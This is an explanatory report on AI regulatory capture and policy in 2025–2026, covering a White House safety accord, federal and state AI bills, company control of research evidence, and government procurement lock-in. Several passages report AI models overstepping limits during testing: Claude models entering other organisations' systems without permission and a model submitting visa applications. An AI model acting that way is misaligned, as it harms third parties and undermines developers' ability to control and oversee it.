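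On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

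The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

No agency enforces the accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The document says Congress or regulators may one day write the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

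At the signing Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members then and does not seem to have named any since. Five days later he created a task force of officials instead, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its head and, among its members, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

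The task force has been more demanding than the accord. Its first action was to tell companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Two days after that report, the task force adopted its charter, which set a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a risk assessment from the president's council of science advisers. Sacks helps lead that council.

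In December the task force agreed on dates with the six companies. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could hire an auditor on time and still wait years for a useful audit.

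The companies had influence over this process. They reviewed the administration's framework and took part in the accord, and the Brockmans had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee the year before. But Trump had opposed AI regulation throughout, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress two weeks before the signing. A binding law probably could not have passed in September 2026, whatever the companies had asked for.

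### Three federal bills

By December members of Congress had put forward much stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

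| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as public release |

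The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep humans in charge of AI research. Most of these provisions would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

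Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licences would formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies face more pressure than a voluntary accord suggests, but it comes from officials' discretion. Whether a company finds this arrangement easier or harder than a statute might depend on how good its relationship with the White House is.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law clearly did not set the limits of the debate over these bills. Politico published the draft in October, when Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to stop. But all three December proposals give the government power to block models, as does the outline that Amodei himself published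 on November 30.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but overriding a Trump veto of any of these bills would require two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance for a compromise on light regulation.

### The case for light or uniform rules

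A weak rule harms the public only if a stronger one would have been better, and there are decent arguments that a stronger rule sometimes would not be.

The best argument for a uniform rule is the cost of obeying many different ones. Suppose ten states pass AI laws and each costs a developer $4 million a year to follow. If the laws all differ, the developer pays $40 million a year. If they are nearly the same, it might pay $4 million for the first and $200,000 for each of the other nine, or $5.8 million in total. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 6.7 percent of it in the first case and about 1 percent in the second. The difference would hardly matter to OpenAI, so the argument is strongest for mid-sized companies. It also depends on how much the laws differ, and on frontier safety California and New York have already come close to a common text without Congress.

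State laws also face a democratic objection. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so a strict law in California can change what people in Ohio are able to use, although they have no vote there. But people in Ohio can also benefit from California's law without paying for it, for example if it prevents a cyberattack on an Ohio hospital.

National rules can be uniform without being weak. Congress could set a single strict standard, or it could set a minimum that states may exceed, as the December bills do. A minimum saves less money than a single standard, but it lets states add protections if the federal law turns out to be too weak. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without setting a national standard.

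The argument for light rules is that lawmakers know too little to write detailed ones well. A detailed duty can be out of date within a year, and a legislature may take much longer to repair it. SB 1047 supports this argument. It set its threshold at 10^26 operations, as SB 53 later did, and according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 models fell below that level. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 regulated models by size instead of danger was at least partly right, although it also applies to SB 53, which he signed.

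In the accidents of 2026, models broke into other companies' systems while their developers were testing them. These accidents are evidence against light rules, but they count more against weakening some clauses than others. An independent audit of how a company contains its models during tests might have prevented the break-ins, while New York's deleted ban probably would not have, because it applied to releases. California's audits would not have started until 2030, yet six leading companies have now promised to hire auditors within three months of signing an accord. Their promise makes it hard to argue that requiring audits was impractical, and suggests that legislators gave up a useful safeguard.

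### Which cases meet the test

None of these cases clearly meets both conditions for capture, though New York's RAISE Act comes closest. Both houses had passed the stronger text, industry groups asked for changes, and Governor Hochul removed the ban, the only provision that would have let the state act before a disaster. If the ban would have done more good than harm, this was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the remaining law is still useful. A record of why Hochul chose the California text, and whether she would have done so without the lobbying, would be better evidence.

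SB 53 is the next most plausible case. The public probably lost something when the audits were removed, but the public evidence linking the companies to that removal is weaker than the evidence linking Anthropic to the changes in SB 1047. Those changes never became policy, because Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto was itself a policy outcome, but he gave a defensible reason for it and had many advisers who did not work for AI companies.

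Companies influenced Europe's rules for general-purpose models, but the final rules still gave them binding duties that the first draft did not contain, and no loss to the public has been demonstrated. The code's treatment of discrimination risks was weakened, which could be a small case of capture, but the drafters' own judgement explains it about as well. The delay for high-risk uses would be capture only if the missing standards were a pretext, and they were not.

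The moratorium most clearly fails the test, because the companies that wanted it lost. Trump's executive order and the accord both suited much of the industry, but he had favoured light regulation before either of them, so the companies' influence may have changed little. The accord could still contribute to capture if companies used it to persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary, and Congress then dropped a bill that would have served the public better. However, the bills have become stronger since the accord was signed.

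## Company control of expertise and evidence, and the effect of open research

Officials who write or enforce AI rules need to know what the models can do, how often they go wrong and whom they harm. The companies have most of that knowledge because they control the models and the records of how people use them, and employ many of the specialists who could interpret either. An official who relies on the companies for facts may come to share much of their view of the technology, even if no one offers a bribe or a job.

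In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical information they submit. AI companies can also gain influence by leaving information out. Suppose a model fails five of its developer's 50 safety tests, and the developer publishes only 30 results, all passes. The published results are accurate, but an official relying on them would estimate the failure rate at zero instead of 10 percent. The official would also not learn about dangers that the company never tested for.

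Shared training can have a similar effect. People qualified to regulate AI are often qualified to work in the industry, and *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private regulators, warns that this can lead to group-think about the risks. Dickinson adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, firms know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions, which is a reason to look for capture but does not show that it has happened. The companies may also be right about a risk, in which case a regulator who adopts their view does the public no harm.

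### Testing by permission

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and recruiting strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Ten other countries have created similar bodies. But the institute cannot legally require developers to provide a model, so it depends on their goodwill.

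In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute nearly lost that access. The White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already declined to submit a model that month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration reversed course in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

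The pressure in this case came from a government, so it is poor evidence of company power, but it does show how easily the testing could stop. A developer that disliked a critical report could withhold its next model from the institute, and the staff know this when they decide what to publish. The vulnerabilities they have found suggest that they have not become lenient, though outsiders can't see which findings stayed private.

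In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute's staff wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. They want to work out good practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards. This is a sensible way to start because developers know their own systems best, but it also lets the companies help draft standards that they may later have to meet. The same post lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner. This is apparently the current name of the former US AI Safety Institute, whose tests were also voluntary.

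### Standards, hearings and advisers

Technical standards can matter as much as the law they support. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for certain duties is presumed to meet them. Whoever writes a standard therefore decides much of what a vague duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing these standards worked for companies or consultancies. The work takes years of meetings, and while a large company can assign an engineer to it, a charity may have nobody to spare.

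Companies have also become the main source of expert testimony in Congress. *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, counts 102 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry supplied 37 percent of the 2025 witnesses, or about 38 people, though its share was once 13 percent. Universities supplied 15 percent, or about 15 people. A committee may invite executives in order to question them harshly, so an invitation doesn't mean that the committee agrees with them. But with so few academics present, there may be nobody in the room who can tell when an executive's technical claim is wrong.

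Companies and investors have more privacy in advisory roles than at a hearing. Such roles include the AI companies' review of the White House safety framework and David Sacks's place on the president's council of science advisers. Officials get expert advice quickly this way, but unless they publish it, outsiders cannot compare it with what the government then did.

### What commenters tell US regulators

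US agencies must invite and consider public comments before they issue most new rules. If companies overwhelm AI regulators with technical material, these comments are one place where it should be visible. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) searched the comments for evidence of this.

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten federal agencies. Each docket was a proposed rule or a request for information about AI that had led to a government response, such as a guidance document or report. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with form letters and unreadable files. That left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenters while holding comment length constant.

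A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. A university comment of the same length cited nearly ten.

| Commenter | All sources cited, relative to businesses | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (no reliable difference) |
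| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as the businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own about as often. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do this unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health policy. Across all groups, 38 organisations, ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

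Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right for the kind Wagner described, since businesses were not overwhelming regulators with references. The result is weaker evidence about information that companies hold back. A developer describing tests of its own unreleased model has no public source to cite, so Tran and colleagues would count its claim as no evidence, though an agency might find it the most useful line in the comment. They also excluded supplementary attachments and did not examine what commenters used each citation to argue.

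They also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

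### Industry arguments in the news

Officials can also come to share an industry's view because they hear its arguments most often. Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of their 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles and recorded which arguments appeared alongside them. They had collected 25 of the articles by hand. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

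They found 49 articles containing an argument that they thought served to justify capture. The most common argument, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and arguments about competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest, such as winning an "AI race", were also among the most common. In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared together with officials repeating the industry's position. These eight come closest to showing that regulators think like the industry, but a minister who wants economic growth may accept the competitiveness argument without being influenced by AI companies.

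The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-collected articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and revolving-door hiring in 24 percent and 5 percent. The actual difference in lobbying between the two sets of events was surely smaller, because the hand-collected articles were already about capture, while the Reuters articles covered summits and mostly described the summits themselves.

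Reporters rarely learn of private meetings, so a sample of news may miss the most effective lobbying but include plenty about failed public campaigns. A count of arguments also can't show whether officials believed them or whether they were true. Birhane and colleagues did not count the arguments favoured by people who want more regulation, so there is no baseline for judging whether the industry's were unusually common. In the University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team accepts that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

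### Who does AI research and who pays for it

University researchers could give officials a second opinion. But companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), so the strongest models that academics study are usually ones a company built and controls.

Companies pay for a much smaller share of published research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year in the data. From 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit funders supported about 51 percent of papers. The company figures are minimums because they leave out funding that authors did not acknowledge and may miss papers by companies'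 own staff.

Company-funded papers had more influence than their number suggests. About 12 percent of them were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Companies may choose strong researchers and give them more compute, which would produce better papers as well as more citations.

Papers about AI's effects on society matter more for regulation than papers about improving models. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Such a tie may be years old and may not have affected the paper. It would be more useful to know whether researchers with ties study different topics from those without them.

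Social media research provides some evidence of this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the research in top journals had industry ties that the authors could have disclosed, and that most authors did not disclose them. Research with ties paid less attention to the effects of platforms' large-scale features. If AI research follows the same pattern, researchers might not ask the questions that are most awkward for companies, even if each paper is sound.

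*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in AI companies' own research, which increasingly concentrated on what happens before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. The study compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Developers hold the records that would show how a model in use affects customers, patients or voters, so university researchers who might want to study those effects lack the data.

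Universities are also losing the people who could do such work. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The comparison varies both career length and citations, so it exaggerates the effect of either. But regulators looking for independent experts on frontier models will often want the kind of researcher who has just left for industry.

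### What the companies publish

Frontier developers now disclose much less about how they build their models than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest systems. Of the 95 most notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

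The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as the sources of its training data or who tested the model before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle.

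The fall is overstated because the 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Among companies in both editions, Google lost only six points and Anthropic five, but OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Some disclosures also stopped, which the new scoring can't explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

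The companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that saw the answers to 20 of 100 questions during training might get all 20 right, along with half of the other 80. It would score 60 percent, although it can answer only 50 percent of questions that are new to it. Regulators and other outsiders can't correct the score without knowing the overlap.

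Companies have fewer reasons to publish than they once did. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but rivals built on it, probably without paying.

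Many AI start-ups have never published much research. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford studied all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never had a researcher as the first or last author of a scientific paper or preprint, according to a July 2026 article in *Science*, reprinted by Roughly Daily. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 percent of the citations. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told *Science* that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough for others to check its work.

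Even developers that share their models have become less open about how they made them. Models with disclosed training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads of open models in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Developers may also never release some future models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. If developers kept a model internal, regulators would depend on them even to learn that it existed.

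### How open research weakens and strengthens the companies

Publishing research helps outsiders check it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that 94 percent of papers at five leading conferences in 2024 were empirical. Readers can verify a mathematical proof from the paper alone, but to verify an experiment they need the code, the data and a full description of the method. If a company publishes only a result, readers have to take it on trust.

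Openness also lets people outside the company gain expertise. Students can learn how a large model behaves by experimenting on one, and some of them will later advise governments. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that frontier developers be required to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety and interpretability studies that used versions of Meta's Llama models. Developers later applied several of the resulting techniques to their own closed models, so the research benefited the companies as well as anyone who wanted to know whether a safety method worked.

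A company can also use research to attract staff and shape the debate. Researchers want credit for their discoveries, and Fortune reports that the analysts who tracked departures from DeepMind suspect its publication rules made the company less attractive. The departures came at about the same time as the rules, but that is weak evidence because rivals were also offering enormous pay. If the analysts are right, publishing helps a company draw independent experts out of universities while giving those who remain more to study.

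A company's choice of topics can also influence officials. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its research publications. The words "safety" and "risk" dominated both, while "ethics" was marginal. Officials who learned about AI mainly from OpenAI might think of dangerous models before issues such as working conditions or copyright. But word counts can't show that officials did so, and a company that trains frontier models has good reason to write about their dangers.

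OpenAI's perplexity proposal of November 2026 shows both effects. Because the company published its figures, Anthropic and outside analysts could examine the idea and find weaknesses in it, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had made the same case to officials in private. But much of the discussion then concerned the measure OpenAI had chosen, and a proposal based on something no company had measured would have been harder to debate.

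Publication therefore limits a company's power most when outsiders can use the material to reach conclusions the company would dislike. Code, data and failed tests help them much more than a polished report of selected results, but a company is less likely to release those voluntarily. Publishing everything also has risks. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Science* that AI research, open or secret, could speed up the development of models that make cyberattacks easier. Officials could reduce this danger by giving sensitive details to trusted testers and publishing the rest, but testers who need permission would be in the same position as the UK institute.

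### Whether to regulate before the evidence is in

If companies hold most of the evidence about AI, requiring more evidence before regulating can favour them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this happened with tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries kept calling for more research long after the dangers were clear. They worry that "evidence-based AI policy" could be used to delay regulation in the same way. Some harms are also hard to measure in advance, and a technology can work well for years before it fails badly, as the space shuttle Challenger did when it exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

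Their opponents include people with different interests. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that AI regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood the risk that AI adds to existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there is no past data for estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by highly advanced AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

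Casper and colleagues point out that five of those 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article should have told readers, but the affiliations do not make its argument wrong. Acting on a guess can do harm. Europe's privacy law apparently drove many small apps off the market, and a compute threshold that seemed reasonable in 2024 missed most of Anthropic's models two years later. A rule against the wrong danger also uses up staff and political support that a better rule would need.

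The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (such as a duty to report accidents). They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, records of compute use, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

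An invented example shows why the distinction helps. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 million a year and halve the yearly chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. If the chance without the rule is 2 percent, the rule prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, a net gain of $50 million. If it is 0.2 percent, the rule prevents only $10 million, a net loss of $40 million. A regulator who thinks the two cases are equally likely would expect a gain of $5 million a year from imposing the rule now.

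If a year of incident reports would reveal the true chance, the regulator would do better to wait. It would give up the $5 million expected from the rule that year and spend another $5 million on the reports. After that, it would impose the rule only if the danger were high, for an average gain of $25 million a year.

Now suppose the accident would do $100 billion of damage. The rule would then be worth its cost at either probability, because even at the lower one it would prevent at least $100 million of expected damage a year. Waiting for the reports would only prolong the danger. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad an accident could be, which is also the hardest thing to learn from past data.

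Process rules also burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers had already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list, but this does not address the burden on mid-sized companies that had made no such promise. Companies also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers or courts.

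Companies may never create some of this evidence unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer reports a design danger by email, an opposing lawyer could later use the message in court. A company that follows such advice can truthfully tell a regulator that it has no record of a problem. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures, a government institute to study AI. California's SB 53 has since made several of the others compulsory for large developers, so officials there will no longer have to rely entirely on what companies choose to tell them.

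## Governments and armed forces as customers of AI companies

Governments regulate AI companies and also buy from them. How willing officials are to discipline a supplier depends partly on how hard it would be to leave that supplier.

### How a purchase becomes dependence

Lock-in tends to build gradually. A company offers a very low initial price, which lets an agency start without a long comparison of suppliers. Technicians connect the company's model to the agency's data and software, and security officials approve it for certain kinds of sensitive information. Employees learn to get good answers from it and store their projects in it. When the first contract ends, the agency would have to repeat most of this work to switch to a different model.

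An agency that cares only about cost should therefore leave only if:

yearly gain from switching × remaining years of use > cost of switching

Suppose a department could get an equally good model from a rival supplier for $1 million less a year, but switching would cost $3 million, mostly in staff time for retraining and rebuilding software. The department should stay if it expects to need a model for only two more years, because it would spend $3 million to save $2 million, but it should switch if it expects to need one for five more years, because it would then save $5 million.

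In the two-year case, the supplier could raise its price by almost another $500,000 a year without losing the customer. This can make a cheap first year a good investment. At a normal price of $191 per user, giving 10,000 people a free year costs the supplier $1.91 million in lost sales. If it can then charge nearly $1.5 million a year more than its rival for two years, it gets back nearly $3 million.

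Lock-in also affects disputes unrelated to price. Before any price rise, the department in the two-year case would lose $1 million by leaving, so it may put up with a broken promise that costs it less than that.

### Near-free AI for US agencies

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that an agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year (GSA, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that the subscription had previously cost $191 per user, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Six days after the OpenAI announcement, GSA announced a $1 offer from Anthropic to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). Google's price was 47 cents per agency.

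By May 2026 federal agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the OneGov deals, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power as a result of the low prices. She thinks the offers created a good deal of lock-in through habit, though little technical lock-in to any one product. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning that a supplier may price below cost to win a customer and recover the money later.

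The original offers expired in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies for each token their staff use, while Google has twice extended its old price.

| Company | Offer in 2025 | Terms at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% discount on usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 for a year | 40% discount on usage until January 2029 |
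| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency until the end of February 2027 |

The new prices are much higher than $1 but do not look like those of suppliers with captive customers. If 1,000 employees each used tokens with a list price of $20 a month, their agency would pay OpenAI $120,000 a year after the discount, which is less than the old subscription. GSA also says OpenAI's agreement has no minimum order. However, an analyst quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) pointed out that agencies may find it hard to budget for usage, because a few heavy users can run up most of the bill. The discounts will also end, and by then agencies will have had more than three years to get used to the products.

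GSA estimates the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. It does not explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the offers with list prices, the estimate is too high, because few agencies would have bought so many subscriptions at full price.

The Department of Health and Human Services provides the best evidence of lock-in so far. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, it announced that it would buy more Claude services without competition because it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Alder (2026) reports in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that the department wanted fairly ordinary functions, such as chat, drafting and summaries, which other companies also sell. Tillipman read the notice as an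 admission of dependence.

But the same department has shown that it can switch suppliers. Its Food and Drug Administration had used Claude in an internal chatbot called Elsa, and began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini after President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also describes the new award as a stopgap until it can hold a competition among several suppliers. Switching was expensive or inconvenient enough that officials avoided it when they could, but they did it for one tool when ordered to.

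GSA had tried to make switching easier with USAi, a government platform for AI tools. It was free at first, but agencies have had to pay for it since September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). They now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, while Google's product still costs them 47 cents. Google extended that price in November, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). An agency that chooses the cheapest option today would therefore tie itself to one company.

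### Partnerships with the UK government

Outside the United States, AI companies have often started with broad agreements instead of sales. The UK signed one with Anthropic in February 2025. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes it as a plan to help transform public services. According to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, the UK formed a partnership with Google Cloud in early July to replace outdated government technology, and one with OpenAI later that month.

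The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) covers finding uses for OpenAI's models across government, possibly including justice, defence and education. OpenAI may also help build data centres and share technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memorandum is not legally binding and leaves later purchasing decisions open.

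These agreements matter mainly because they give companies access to government. OpenAI can help officials decide what they might use AI for before companies compete to supply it, and it discusses safety with the same department. When a member of Parliament asked in March 2026 whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with the companies, the minister pointed to the published texts and to work already under way. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reproduces the answer, includes the example of an assistant that Anthropic is developing for GOV.UK, the government's website. The agreements create no lock-in by themselves, since a government can leave one freely, but replacing Anthropic will become harder if millions of people come to rely on that assistant.

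Critics of the UK deals point to Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software. According to DESIblitz, it worked for the government for £1 during the pandemic and later won a £330 million contract with the National Health Service. The cheap work may have helped it win, but it could also have won because it had the best bid. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the UK government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. The committee urged ministers to use a break clause in the health contract in 2027, and said in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) that lock-in is not inevitable.

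A foreign customer of an American AI company also depends on the US government. Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in July 2026 after Washington lifted export controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026). Days later, a UK parliamentary committee cited recent US restrictions as an example of how foreign powers could cut off key technologies, according to *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Lock-in to an American model can therefore give Washington leverage over an ally, even if the company that makes the model never uses its own leverage.

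### From bans on military work to Pentagon contracts

OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of use until January 2024, when it removed that wording. By the end of the year it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

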